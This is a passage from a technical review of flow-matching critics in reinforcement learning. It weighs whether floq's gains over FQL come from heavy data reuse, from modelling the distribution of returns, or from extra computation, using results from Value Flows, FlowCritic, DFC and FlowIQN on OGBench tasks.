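The main comparison uses UTD ratios of 32, 64 and 128. At these ratios, floq generally reached higher success rates with fewer environment steps, and its training stayed stable even at 128. The appendix adds lower ratios, which show where the advantage begins.

At a ratio of 1, neither critic made meaningful progress. From about 8 upwards, floq did better in most environments on both measures. At 64 and 128, the monolithic critic occasionally matched floq's final success rate, but its learning curves were generally less stable. Instability matters when training has to stop at a particular moment, because the agent may be much worse then than it was shortly before.

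It is tempting to read the threshold of 8 as the point where heavy reuse starts to damage monolithic critics. But the total number of updates also rises with the ratio:

| UTD ratio | Updates in 200,000 environment steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 million |
| 8 | 1.6 million |
| 32 | 6.4 million |
| 64 | 12.8 million |
| 128 | 25.6 million |

In the offline experiments, both methods trained for two million updates. At a ratio of 1 the agents get only a tenth as many, so it isn't surprising that both fail. At a ratio of 8 they get nearly as many as in an offline run, and the difference between the critics appears at about that ratio. The threshold may simply be the point at which the agents have trained long enough for any difference to show.

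FQL sometimes catches up with floq in final success at the highest ratios. If growing damage from reuse were the main reason for floq's lead, we would expect the gap to widen as the ratio rises. Reuse may still do damage, since the extra updates could help and harm the critic at the same time, and the unstable curves suggest that something does go wrong. But final success alone doesn't clearly show that the damage grows.

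### The same tasks without new data

Even when neither agent collected new data, floq's success rate was about twice FQL's. On the four default tasks in the March experiment, FQL averaged 33% offline, while floq averaged 71% with its best settings and 67% with its default settings. This comparison is a rough check on how much of the doubling depends on online training.

The gains varied widely across the four tasks. In the giant AntMaze floq went from 11% to 86%, while in AntSoccer both methods scored 49%. Three of the four, the giant AntMaze and the two HumanoidMaze tasks, are also among the four default tasks with the largest offline gains (the other is the Cube task with two blocks). The twofold advantage on these tasks therefore probably overstates floq's advantage on a typical OGBench task.

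The high-UTD experiment also resembles offline training. At a ratio of 128, an agent has made 2.56 million updates after 20,000 environment steps. That is more than in a full offline run, yet new transitions make up at most about 2% of the buffer. If floq is far ahead by then, that may be mostly because it learns more from the old data.

This makes the result less surprising, but it is still useful, because someone with a large dataset and a slow robot would want the agent to learn as much as possible from the old data before acting again. The experiment also shows that floq's training doesn't break down over many more updates than in the offline runs. It is weaker evidence that floq's advantage comes from coping better with heavy data reuse, because the advantage on these tasks was about as large without heavy reuse.

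### Environment steps and computing time

The fivefold saving is in environment steps, not computing time, and Agrawalla and colleagues give no wall-clock times for this experiment. In their conference slides, they make clear that the very fast improvement they describe occurs when data is limited. In their lay summary for ICML, however, they call the resulting systems "faster to train", which readers could easily take to mean less computing time.

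The running times in the floq paper allow a rough estimate of how much computing time floq needs compared with FQL. If the March experiment used the same numbers of integration steps as the fine-tuning experiment, floq took 4 steps in the giant AntMaze, 8 in the medium HumanoidMaze and 16 in the large one. With these settings, a floq update took about 3, 2.5 and 5.6 times as long as an FQL update. At the same UTD ratio, a fifth of the environment steps also means a fifth of the updates. If the saving were exactly fivefold in all three mazes, floq would need about 60% of FQL's computing time in the giant AntMaze, 50% in the medium HumanoidMaze and 110% in the large one.

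So floq might still save computing time on some tasks, but far less than a factor of five, and on others it might save none. These estimates leave out the time spent simulating the environment. On a physical robot, needing fewer environment steps could matter much more than the extra computation.

### Seeds and repetitions

Agrawalla and colleagues plot the standard deviation across random seeds for the high-UTD experiment but don't state how many seeds they ran. With three seeds, as in the floq paper, one failed run can lower a task's average by up to a third, so a factor of two on a single task would be quite uncertain. A consistent lead across several tasks and UTD ratios is better evidence than any single factor.

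Other groups have included floq in their comparisons, but often by copying the original scores. Groom and colleagues took their floq and FQL results from the floq paper. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) takes its floq scores from a later paper by another group, and the scores for four of the Cube tasks with two blocks are identical to the original ones. When tables agree because the scores were copied, they are evidence from only one set of runs.

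*TQL*, a 2026 Stanford paper by Dong, Hung and colleagues, makes a somewhat different comparison. It studies critics built from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Over 25 manipulation tasks, it lists averages of 34% for floq and 27% for FQL, both after one million training steps. This suggests that floq's lead doesn't depend on the longer training in the original comparison. However, the floq scores come from training logs that the floq team had released, so these are not new runs either.

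Dong and colleagues trained floq themselves to test how it performs with larger networks. They varied the critic's size from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters and found that the earlier methods they tested, including floq and FQL, lost an average of 10.6% in performance from the smallest size to the largest. They plotted each method only relative to its own smallest version, so the plot doesn't show whether floq beat FQL in their runs. The runs were also entirely offline. No other group appears to have published a replication of the high-UTD experiment.

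## The view that the gain comes from modelling the distribution of returns

Floq learns to predict the average return, but several other flow-matching critics learn the whole distribution of returns, and their designers see this as the main reason to use a flow. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Flows*, argue that ordinary critics reduce the distribution to one number and lose information that could improve training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, call that number an "information bottleneck" and reason that a policy able to represent many different behaviours needs an equally expressive critic. If this view is right, flow-matching critics do well because they represent the distribution of returns, which ordinary critics can't.

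### The random return

Distributional reinforcement learning treats the return $Z(s,a)$ as a random quantity and tries to learn how likely each value is. It replaces the ordinary Bellman equation with

$$Z(s,a) \overset{d}{=} r + \gamma\, Z(S',A').$$

The capital letters denote the random next state and action, and the $d$ means that both sides have the same distribution, though individual samples may differ.

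Suppose that after a certain action the maze robot takes a ten-step route half the time and a hundred-step route the other half. Its return is either −9.6 or −63.4. The Q-value is the average, −36.5, which neither route produces.

Taking the mean of both sides of the distributional Bellman equation gives the ordinary Bellman equation. A perfect distributional critic and a perfect ordinary critic would therefore give the same Q-values, and a policy that picks actions by their Q-values would behave the same with either. If modelling the distribution helps such a policy, it must do so by helping the network learn the Q-values.

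Modelling the distribution might produce the gain by making the network learn finer distinctions. An action that always leads to a 45-step route has a Q-value of about −36.4, almost the same as that of the action above. An ordinary critic can represent the two actions in the same way, but a distributional critic has to represent them differently, and the features it learns for this may be useful elsewhere. The distribution also indicates how uncertain each return is, which the training procedure can use to weight the data.

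Each exact application of the distributional Bellman equation shrinks the distance between the estimated distribution and the true one to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, where distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a real network, each update also introduces an error. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) prove in *FlowCritic* that if this error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the estimate ends up within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true distribution. With a discount factor of 0.99, that bound is $100\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is loose. Ordinary TD learning has a similar guarantee for the mean, so this result doesn't favour either kind of critic.

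### Bins and quantiles

C51, which Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced in 2017, represents the distribution with 51 fixed return values and learns a probability for each. The Bellman equation shifts and shrinks these values, so a return of −40 in the next state can become −40.6 in the current one. The new values usually fall between the fixed ones, so C51 has to split their probability between the neighbouring fixed values.

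IQN, published by Dabney and colleagues in 2018, learns quantiles instead. Given a fraction such as 0.9, the network outputs the return below which 90% of returns should lie. It learns to find that point through a loss that penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates.

C51 needs a range of returns chosen in advance and can't represent detail finer than its bins. Dong and colleagues similarly object that quantile methods use a finite number of quantiles. This objection applies less to IQN, whose network can take any fraction between 0 and 1, as Zhong and colleagues point out. Flows therefore have a clearer advantage in flexibility over C51 than over IQN.

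### From an averaged target to a sampled one

A flow represents the distribution of returns without using bins or fractions. It turns each starting value into one sample of the return, and many samples together approximate the distribution. The distribution can have several peaks because the velocity field can move different starting values to different peaks.

To train such a critic, one carries a single noise sample $z'$ through the target network at the next state and uses the result as it is:

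$$\tilde y = r + \gamma\,\psi_{\bar\theta}(z' \mid s',a').$$

The velocity field then learns the line from fresh noise $z$ to $\tilde y$:

$$L_{\text{dist}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v_\theta(t,\,(1-t)z + t\tilde y \mid s,a) - (\tilde y - z)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is a distributional backup. Floq's loss differs only in averaging the target over several samples $z'$ before training. Agrawalla and colleagues take the distributional form from Expressive Value Learning, a method by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues that also trains a flow-matching critic on the full distribution of returns.

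Suppose the target network's samples at the next state are −60 half the time and −100 otherwise. With a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the sampled targets are −60.4 and −100, while floq's averaged target is close to −80.2. An ideal distributional critic maps the higher half of its starting values to −60.4 and the lower half to −100, which gives a mean output of −80.2. An ideal floq critic has the same mean output but maps every starting value to −80.2.

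Floq averages only over the noise, so its critic can still capture some of the variation that comes from random next states and actions. But the next backup averages this variation out, whereas in a distributional critic it accumulates over the rest of the episode.

### Giving uncertain transitions more weight

Value Flows adds two things to this basic scheme. One is a loss that applies the Bellman equation throughout the flow, and not only to the finished samples. If $z_t$ is a point on a path at the next state, the velocity at $r + \gamma z_t$ should match the target network's velocity at $z_t$:

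$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v_\theta(t,\, r+\gamma z_t \mid s,a) - v_{\bar\theta}(t,\, z_t \mid s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies this perfectly, so Dong and colleagues add a loss of the form $L_{\text{dist}}$ to anchor the flow. Results were poor without the anchor on both tasks they tested. Training with the anchor alone brought success close to zero on two tasks. This second result is surprising, because floq's network remained a strong critic when Agrawalla and colleagues trained it with much the same loss. The failure may therefore come from other details of Value Flows.

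The other addition is an estimate of how much the return varies. Let $\phi(\varepsilon)$ be the return that the flow reaches from Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. If a small change in the noise changes the return five times as much, the returns have a standard deviation of about 5 and a variance of about 25. The variance estimate is therefore the average of the squared derivative, $\mathbb{E}[(\partial\phi/\partial\varepsilon)^2]$. Computing the derivative by backpropagating through all the integration steps would be slow and unstable. Dong and colleagues avoid this by updating the derivative $D$ alongside the flow, starting from $D = 1$:

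$$D \leftarrow D\,\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{K}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial z}\Big).$$

For Gaussian noise, the average squared derivative is never smaller than the true variance. It can be much larger if the flow separates neighbouring starting values into different peaks, so the estimate is least accurate for the distributions that flows are supposed to handle best. The weight built from it limits the damage:

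$$w = \sigma\big(-\tau/|D|\big) + 0.5,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a tunable constant. The weight always lies between 0.5 and 1, so the most uncertain transitions count at most twice as much as the most certain. On two tasks, a well-chosen $\tau$ raised success by an average of 60% compared with constant weights. This is a benefit of modelling the distribution, since the weights depend on its spread, but it doesn't show how well the critic would do without modelling the distribution at all.

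Dong and colleagues report that Value Flows raised success rates by a factor of 1.3 on average over earlier methods, across 37 tasks in which the agent observes the state directly and 25 in which it sees images. The table shows percentage success rates on the state-based OGBench tasks, averaged over five tasks per environment and eight seeds. CODAC is a version of IQN that adds a penalty for optimistic estimates.

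| Environment | FQL | C51 | IQN | CODAC | Value Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, two blocks | 29 | 2 | 42 | 61 | 69 |
| Cube, three blocks | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Puzzle, 3×3 | 30 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 87 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 | 17 | 0 | 27 | 20 | 27 |
| Scene | 56 | 4 | 40 | 55 | 59 |
| Average | 27 | 1 | 26 | 32 | 51 |

C51 and IQN also learn distributions, but on average neither did better than FQL, which learns only the mean. Modelling the distribution is therefore not enough by itself. Value Flows did much better than C51 and IQN, so its flow, extra loss or weighting must matter too.

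Value Flows' results also compare well with those in the floq paper. On the Cube tasks with two blocks, Value Flows reached 69% and floq 47%. In the 3×3 Puzzle, Value Flows reached 87% and floq 37%. The two were about level in the 4×4 Puzzle and Scene. This comparison is probably the best evidence that modelling the distribution helps a flow-matching critic, but the figures come from separate papers whose methods differ in several ways. For example, in the offline experiments, Value Flows draws 16 actions from a policy that imitates the data and takes the one with the highest estimated value, while floq and FQL train a one-step policy.

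For online fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues gave Value Flows a one-step policy like FQL's, which makes this closer to a comparison of critics alone. Value Flows finished ahead in the medium HumanoidMaze, with 86% to FQL's 22%, but FQL finished ahead on three of the six tasks, including the two-block task (92% to 79%) and the three-block task (83% to 70%). On twelve simulated-hand tasks from D4RL, an older benchmark, Value Flows scored 50 offline and FQL scored 52.

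Dong and colleagues also checked whether Value Flows learns the right distribution by comparing its predictions with the returns from 5,000 episodes of one Scene task. Its distribution was three times closer to the real one than the better of C51's and CODAC's. C51 produced a noisy distribution with several peaks, and CODAC's collapsed to a single peak. CODAC still succeeded 85% of the time on this task, compared with 97% for Value Flows and 76% for FQL, so an agent can apparently do well with a poor estimate of the distribution.

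Another experiment varied the number of integration steps in the return model. With two blocks, one or two steps worked nearly as well as ten. In the 3×3 Puzzle, success was close to zero with one or two steps, and 20% lower with five steps than with ten. Dong and colleagues suggest that more steps make the return distribution more expressive and accurate.

As in the earlier example with data at −1 and +1, the ideal velocity at time 0 points to the mean. A single full Euler step therefore lands on the mean from every starting value, which makes the sampled target an expected value. The single-step critic's success on the Cube task then implies that it didn't need most of the distribution there. It failed on the Puzzle task, but using one step removes the repeated computation as well as the distribution, and either loss could explain the failure.

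Value Flows uses the same property to choose actions. Its Q-value is the average initial velocity, which it can compute without integrating the flow. It integrates the flow only to compute the training targets and the weights.

### Giving uncertain states less weight

FlowCritic uses the spread in the opposite way. Zhong and colleagues build FlowCritic into PPO, a popular method that learns from freshly collected data and limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO's critic estimates the value of a state, and the policy learns from whether its actions turned out better or worse than that estimate.

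For each state, the flow produces ten sample returns, each in five Euler steps. FlowCritic discards the highest sample and averages the other nine, which guards against overestimation without a second critic. It then computes a ratio $\kappa$, the standard deviation of the ten samples divided by the absolute value of their mean. The state's weight in the policy update is proportional to $e^{-0.1\kappa}$, so states with noisier samples count less.

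This is compatible with Value Flows, because the two methods weight different parts of training. Value Flows weights the critic's loss, on the reasoning that a complicated distribution needs more fitting, whereas FlowCritic weights the policy's updates to keep noisy estimates from skewing the policy.

FlowCritic had the highest average return on all 12 simulated robot tasks, with five seeds per task. Zhong and colleagues compared it with plain PPO and six variants, including versions with C51, IQN and ensembles of critics. Its lead over the best alternative was tiny on some tasks, such as 69.6 against 69.2 with a four-legged robot called Anymal, and large on others, such as 1,044 against 743 with a robot hand called AllegroHand. Training took about 60% longer than with plain PPO.

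When Zhong and colleagues removed one component at a time on a single task, performance fell most without the weighting. This suggests that much of the gain on that task comes from using the distribution's spread. But the PPO versions with C51 and IQN ran without the weighting, even though one could compute the same weights from the distributions they learn. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of the flow with that of the weighting. It also doesn't include a flow-matching critic trained on averaged targets.

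It is also unclear whether the weight measures the randomness of returns. In a small test problem, the ratio was high where rewards were noisy, as intended, but it also rose in regions where the critic had no training data. Zhong and colleagues consider this useful because estimates there are unreliable too. But part of the signal then reflects uncertainty from missing data, which other methods estimate without learning a return distribution, for example by comparing the predictions of an ensemble. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty either.

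FlowCritic is less relevant to the March paper than its results might suggest, because it uses PPO. PPO collects new data for each round of training and makes four passes over it, so the critic never has to learn from a large store of old data.

### Distilling the distribution

The Distributional Flow Critic (DFC), from Chen and colleagues, is closer to floq because it also builds on FQL. It keeps FQL's policy and settings but replaces the critic with two networks. The first is a flow trained on sampled targets with a loss of the form $L_{\text{dist}}$. The second turns noise into a return in one pass and learns to match the flow's distribution through a quantile loss. The policy trains on the second network.

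Floq divides the work in the same way, but its distilled critic keeps only the mean. DFC's distilled critic keeps the distribution and averages samples from it to give the policy a value. The policy still learns from a single number per action, so DFC doesn't remove the bottleneck that Chen and colleagues describe. If modelling the distribution helps, it helps by making that number more accurate.

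DFC had the best or nearly the best result on most of the 73 tasks. In the 4×4 Puzzle, for example, it reached 35%, compared with 17% for FQL. Because the policies are the same, this is a cleaner comparison of critics than the offline one in *Value Flows*.

Chen and colleagues also came closest to separating the flow from the distribution. They tested a "flow-only" critic and a "distributional-only" critic alongside the full method. Averaging their offline scores over the 50 standard OGBench tasks gives the following success rates:

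| Critic | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| FQL | 44 |
| Flow only | 47 |
| Distributional only | 50 |
| DFC | 53 |

These averages use the individual task scores. The paper's summary lists DFC at 19% in the large HumanoidMaze, but the five task scores for that environment average 8%.

At face value, modelling the distribution contributes about six points and the flow about three, which together make up roughly the full gain. The flow-only critic was also unstable. On one task in the medium HumanoidMaze, its success rate fell from 98% to 0% during fine-tuning, while FQL's rose from 74% to 79%. These results are good evidence for the distributional view if the flow-only critic learned only the mean.

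However, Chen and colleagues don't specify whether that critic used averaged or sampled targets. If it used sampled targets, it learned the distribution too, and the experiment only compares different ways of learning one. If it used averaged targets, it resembles the early version of floq that did no better than a monolithic critic, so a weak result wouldn't be surprising.

### When the distribution matters in itself

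Some problems can't be solved with the mean return alone. A robot operator may accept a slightly lower average return to avoid rare accidents. A common measure of this risk is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which at the 10% level is the average of the worst tenth of returns.

Dong and colleagues tested this with an 11-state problem about whether to replace a machine. Keeping the old machine gives the best average return but carries a large risk at the end of the chain, so the best policy under CVaR replaces it there. Value Flows learned to do this in about 600 gradient steps, roughly as fast as IQN, while C51 hadn't learned it after 5,000. Ordinary Q-learning quickly found the policy with the best average return, but kept taking the risk because it estimates only the mean. Floq would have the same limitation, since it also estimates only the mean.

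Zhong and colleagues also report a CVaR score, averaged over their 12 tasks after rescaling. FlowCritic scored 0.97 and the next best method 0.54. But FlowCritic's policy isn't trained to maximise CVaR, and an agent with much higher returns overall will often have better worst cases.

Value Flows and DFC both choose actions by mean return in their OGBench experiments, so the ability to avoid rare bad outcomes can't explain their higher success rates there.

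## Testing the distributional view

In the March paper, Agrawalla and colleagues tested whether a flow-matching critic benefits from learning the distribution of returns. They took one such critic, floq, and changed only its training target.

### Changing only the backup

The researchers replaced floq's expected-value backup with a distributional one, which doesn't average the return samples, and kept the network, number of integration steps, noise interval and other settings the same. For four default tasks, the table lists the expected-value result first and the distributional result second. The variance measures how much the critic's output changes with the starting noise.

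| Task | Success (%) | Mean Q-value | Variance over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidMaze, large | 52 / 30 | −180 / −170 | 0.2 / 4.5 |
| AntMaze, giant | 86 / 74 | −190 / −200 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Cube, two blocks | 72 / 72 | −130 / −130 | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| HumanoidMaze, medium | 94 / 94 | −170 / −170 | 0.3 / 2.3 |

The distributional backup lowered success on two tasks and made no difference on the other two. The critic trained with it produced outputs that varied much more with the noise, so the two versions learned different things. Floq therefore doesn't need to learn the distribution of returns to achieve its gain.

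The distributional version also did far better than FQL's ordinary critic. On these four tasks, FQL averages 28% in the floq paper, while the distributional version averages 68% and the standard version 76%. Most of the gain remains with either backup, so it probably comes from something the two versions share.

Learning the distribution may still help in some cases. The March paper concludes that the results rule out distributional learning as an explanation, but Agrawalla and colleagues call it an "insufficient explanation" in their conference slides, which fits the evidence better. They tested one distributional loss on four tasks and reported neither the number of seeds nor error bars. Three of the four expected-value scores are identical to those in the floq paper, where each is an average of three runs. The standard deviation for the Cube task there was 15 points, so the tie at 72%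 could hide a moderate difference in either direction.

The settings also came from the floq paper, where Agrawalla and colleagues had tuned them for the expected-value backup. Tuning them separately might have raised the distributional scores.

Small differences between the mean Q-values can matter. The discount factor in these mazes is 0.995, so an action is worth −200 if the robot never reaches the goal afterwards. A value of −180 corresponds to a goal about 460 steps away, and −170 to one about 380 steps away. If these averages are taken literally, either the distributional critic in the large HumanoidMaze was too optimistic by about 80 steps, or the other critic was too pessimistic. The policy also depends on how the critic ranks the available actions, and an average over the dataset can't show whether that ranking is correct.

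It is also unclear how well the distributional version learned the distribution, because Agrawalla and colleagues didn't compare its samples with actual returns. In the large HumanoidMaze, a variance of 4.5 means a standard deviation of about 2.1. At a value of −170, that is only about 14 steps more or less on a 380-step route. (Agrawalla and colleagues call the same figures standard deviations in the paper's text, which would make it 30 steps.) A policy that reaches the goal in 30% of episodes probably produces more varied returns than that.

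### Pairing noise with targets

Groom and colleagues suggest one reason a flow might learn the distribution badly. Distributional flow-matching critics usually draw the starting noise and the target return independently, which pairs them at random. FlowIQN, the method in their paper, instead sorts both sets and pairs them in order, the lowest starting value with the lowest target and so on.

Suppose the noise interval runs from −10 to 0, and an action has four equally likely target returns: −100, −90, −60 and −50. One update might pair them like this:

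| Starting value | Random target | Velocity | Sorted target | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −60 | −51 | −100 | −91 |
| −6 | −100 | −94 | −90 | −84 |
| −4 | −50 | −46 | −60 | −56 |
| −1 | −90 | −89 | −50 | −49 |

With random pairing, the next update may match −9 with −50 instead. Over many updates, every starting value is paired with each of the four targets equally often, so the best initial velocity points to their mean, −75.

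This causes problems when the critic takes few integration steps. After the first of two steps, the estimates that started at −9 and −1 have reached −42 and −38. But at that time the training points all lie between −55 and −45 or between −35 and −25, so the network has to compute its second velocity at points where it had no training data. With sorted pairing, the estimate that starts at −9 consistently moves toward the lowest returns and the one that starts at −1 toward the highest. The paths are straight, so in the ideal case even one step is enough.

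The pairing also affects what the loss measures. The distance that the distributional Bellman equation shrinks at every exact update is the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of $n$ returns, the 2-Wasserstein distance is the root mean square gap after sorting:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values in each set. A critic that reproduces the four targets exactly has a distance of zero. Under random pairing, its squared error at time 0 is still 425, the variance of the targets. With ideal sorted pairing, its loss is zero.

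Groom and colleagues prove that the FlowIQN loss limits the distance:

$$W_2^2 \le \frac{e^{2L}-1}{2L}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FlowIQN}}.$$

The constant $L$ limits how sharply the velocity can change with the current estimate. The factor is about 3.2 when $L$ is 1 and about 2,200 when $L$ is 5, so the guarantee can be very loose.

Groom and colleagues explain in their appendix that a similar guarantee holds for the randomly paired loss once one subtracts the part that even a perfect critic can't remove. One can't measure that part during training, but it doesn't depend on the network's weights, so minimising the loss still pushes the critic towards the right distribution. In practice, though, random pairing makes the targets noisier and bends the paths, and the size of the loss doesn't indicate how accurate the critic is.

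Other recent methods change how a flow links noise to Bellman targets. *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a control variate to reduce the variance of updates, and *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) uses a "source-consistent" link.

### How much sorting helps

To isolate the effect of sorting, Groom and colleagues trained the same network with and without it on artificial returns whose true distribution they knew. For returns with two peaks, the 2-Wasserstein error after two integration steps was 0.73 with sorting and 1.87 without. Using 32 steps reduced these errors only to 0.65 and 1.50. IQN and C51 were still much more accurate, at 0.17 and 0.23.

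The researchers also tested decisions that depend on the shape of the distribution. In each of 32 states, the critic had to choose between a safe action with the higher mean and a risky action whose return distribution had two peaks. The correct choice was the action with the higher 90th percentile, which was the risky one in every state. With two integration steps, the sorted version chose correctly 100% of the time and the unsorted version 12%. With 32 steps, the unsorted version reached 57%.

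An agent choosing by mean return would take the safe action here, so the experiment doesn't show that sorting helps such an agent. When both actions had the same mean and differed only in spread, the unsorted version also chose correctly almost every time.

The comparison may also overstate the harm of random pairing. In an ordinary flow-matching critic, the network receives the current estimate but not the starting value. FlowIQN's network also receives the starting value, as a position in the noise interval, and the unsorted version apparently uses the same network. If the network receives a starting value that has no consistent target, the best it can do is move the estimate in a straight line toward the mean of all the targets, and taking more steps wouldn't fully solve this.

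Results on the machine-replacement problem, where the aim was to avoid the worst outcomes, support this reading. The unsorted version didn't find the best policy in any of its six runs. Value Flows also pairs noise and targets at random, but its network doesn't receive the starting value. It found the best policy in five of six runs, as did FlowIQN.

### Accuracy under a fixed policy

Accuracy is harder to measure on robot tasks because each agent's policy changes as it trains. Groom and colleagues therefore froze one FQL policy on a Scene task and trained every critic to predict its returns. They estimated the true return distributions by running 200 simulated episodes from each of 1,578 state-action pairs. The errors below are 2-Wasserstein distances, averaged as interquartile means over five seeds, so lower is better.

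| Critic | Error |
|---|---|
| C51 | 12.2 |
| CODAC | 16.4 |
| IQN | 16.7 |
| FlowIQN | 18.6 |
| Value Flows | 54.2 |

C51 was the most accurate critic and Value Flows was by far the least accurate. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, had found Value Flows three times as accurate as C51 or CODAC on what appears to be the same task. Groom and colleagues object that the earlier test compared critics' predictions for different, still improving policies with returns from a separate reference policy. A critic that correctly predicts low returns for a poor policy would look inaccurate in such a test.

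The new ranking weakens the link between an accurate distribution and a successful agent. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, C51 succeeded on the Scene tasks 4% of the time and Value Flows succeeded 59% of the time. A method that is accurate for a fixed policy may not be accurate when the policy changes, and C51 may fail for reasons other than accuracy. Still, Value Flows' large error is surprising if it does well mainly because it models returns accurately.

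Sorting may not explain FlowIQN's accuracy here. The method was at least as accurate with one sample per transition as with 32, and a single sample leaves nothing to sort. With one sample, FlowIQN still starts from the same position in the noise interval that it used to compute the target, so low starting values stay linked to low returns. That link may account for most of its advantage over Value Flows.

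### Whether better pairing would change the March result

The March loss formula draws the starting noise separately from the noise behind the target, which suggests that Agrawalla and colleagues tested a randomly paired distributional critic. A better pairing might have raised the distributional scores, but neither team has repeated the backup experiment with sorted pairs.

FlowIQN-FQL allows a rough test of the distributional view because it resembles floq with a sorted distributional backup. Groom and colleagues built this version with floq's encodings of the estimate and the time, and trained its policy as in FQL, through a distilled critic. Over the seven environments with results for all three methods, FlowIQN-FQL averaged 34%, floq 45% and FQL 32%.

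FlowIQN-FQL also scored lower than the randomly paired critic in the March experiment on all three default tasks where both were tested: 22% against 74% in the giant AntMaze, 24% against 30% in the large HumanoidMaze, and 63% against 72% on the Cube task. So better pairing doesn't seem to give the distributional backup an advantage. But these are separate implementations, and the large gap in the giant AntMaze suggests that something besides the pairing differs. For instance, Groom and colleagues say they use the same learning rate as floq, but the value they list is ten times as large, which may be a misprint.

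### Floq against other distributional critics

The March paper also claims that floq's kind of critic "consistently" outperforms strong distributional methods. It cites the floq paper, which compares floq with IQN on the ten default tasks. Floq averaged 67% with its best settings, and IQN averaged 50%. Floq did far better in the giant AntMaze (86% to 5%), but IQN did slightly better in AntSoccer (54% to 49%) and the 3×3 Puzzle (20% to 17%).

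Groom and colleagues compare methods more broadly, with five tasks per environment. FlowIQN-R uses the same kind of critic as FlowIQN-FQL but chooses actions the way Value Flows does offline, by taking the best of 8 or 16 candidates. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Environment | IQN | Value Flows | floq | FlowIQN-FQL | FlowIQN-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, two blocks | 64 | 63 | 47 | 52 | 72 |
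| Cube, three blocks | 24 | 20 | – | 10 | 5 |
| Puzzle, 3×3 | 31 | 41 | 37 | 32 | 30 |
| Puzzle, 4×4 | 29 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 47 |
| Scene | 59 | 57 | 58 | 56 | 59 |
| AntMaze, giant | – | – | 51 | 22 | 25 |
| HumanoidMaze, large | – | – | 28 | 17 | 19 |
| AntSoccer | – | – | 65 | 44 | 61 |

Floq did best in the three environments with walking robots but in none of the manipulation environments, so its advantage over the distributional methods was not consistent. On the two-block Cube tasks, it trailed three of the four distributional methods by at least 16 points.

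The comparison isn't entirely even. Floq's copied scores come from three runs per task with the best settings, while Groom and colleagues ran IQN, Value Flows and both versions of FlowIQN themselves, with eight seeds per task. They didn't run IQN or Value Flows on the walking tasks, which would have taken about 1,000 hours of processor time. On those tasks, floq's lead is therefore only over FlowIQN, apart from the smaller comparison with IQN in the floq paper.

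How the agent chooses actions can also matter more than the critic. Switching from FlowIQN-FQL to FlowIQN-R raised success from 17% to 47% in the 4×4 Puzzle and from 52% to 72% on the two-block tasks. FlowIQN-FQL, which trains its policy much as floq does, beats floq by only five points on the two-block tasks, where floq's scores had a standard deviation of 15.

IQN's lead on those tasks is harder to dismiss, because Groom and colleagues say its policy was trained with the same FQL-style method. The lead comes almost entirely from three tasks that the March experiment didn't cover. IQN scored 92%, 21% and 83% on these, while floq scored 50%, 8% and 50%. On the default task, floq was slightly ahead, at 72% to 68%. The tie between the two backups on the default task may therefore be weak evidence about the other two-block tasks.

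Value Flows also did worse in the new runs than in its own paper. Dong and colleagues had reported 87% in the 3×3 Puzzle, far above floq's 37%. Using Dong and colleagues' code and settings, Groom and colleagues got 41%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Across the five manipulation environments, Value Flows averaged 41%, down from the reported 51%, while IQN rose from 26% to 41%. In these runs, learning the distribution with a flow had no overall advantage over IQN, an older method.

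### Random environments and online training

According to Groom and colleagues, the OGBench tasks they used are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Returns vary only because the policy picks its actions at random. With so little randomness, a distributional critic may help less than it would on a slippery floor or with unreliable machinery. The backup experiment used tasks from the same benchmark, so it doesn't settle which backup would do better when the same action can have different results.

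Random outcomes would also be harder for FlowIQN. Suppose an action leads to a target of exactly −60 half the time and exactly −100 the other half. Each recorded transition contains only one outcome, so all its target samples are equal and sorting them changes nothing. A given starting value is paired with −60 in some updates and −100 in others, so the critic learns the average, −80. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that FlowIQN underestimates the spread in this situation, and that drawing more samples per transition doesn't help.

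The critic may average over different returns even in deterministic tasks. In each update, FlowIQN draws one next action per transition and uses it for all the samples. If other next actions would lead to different returns, the critic will probably average over those returns. It may then have learned little of the return distribution on OGBench, which would make FlowIQN-FQL a poor stand-in for a distributional version of floq.

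All of these robot experiments were offline. Nahim and colleagues describe distributional flow critics as largely untested in online training, where the distribution of returns keeps shifting. Agrawalla and colleagues didn't repeat the backup comparison in the online setting that produced the doubled performance and the fivefold saving.

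## The view that the gain comes from more computation or more training signal

Floq's advantage may have a simpler source than modeling the return distribution. With eight integration steps, floq passes its estimate through a four-layer network eight times, so each Q-value takes 32 layers of computation, compared with four in FQL. It may therefore perform better just because it is a deeper critic. Its training may also help, since learning the right velocity for many starting values and times may improve the network's features. If either explanation is correct, a deeper network or an added training task might bring the same benefit without flow matching.

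The extra tasks use no extra data. In each update, floq fits one velocity per transition, just as FQL fits one value, and both come from the same kind of TD target. The starting value and the time are random numbers that contain no information about the environment. So if the extra tasks help, it must be by changing how the network learns.

### Eight critics instead of eight steps

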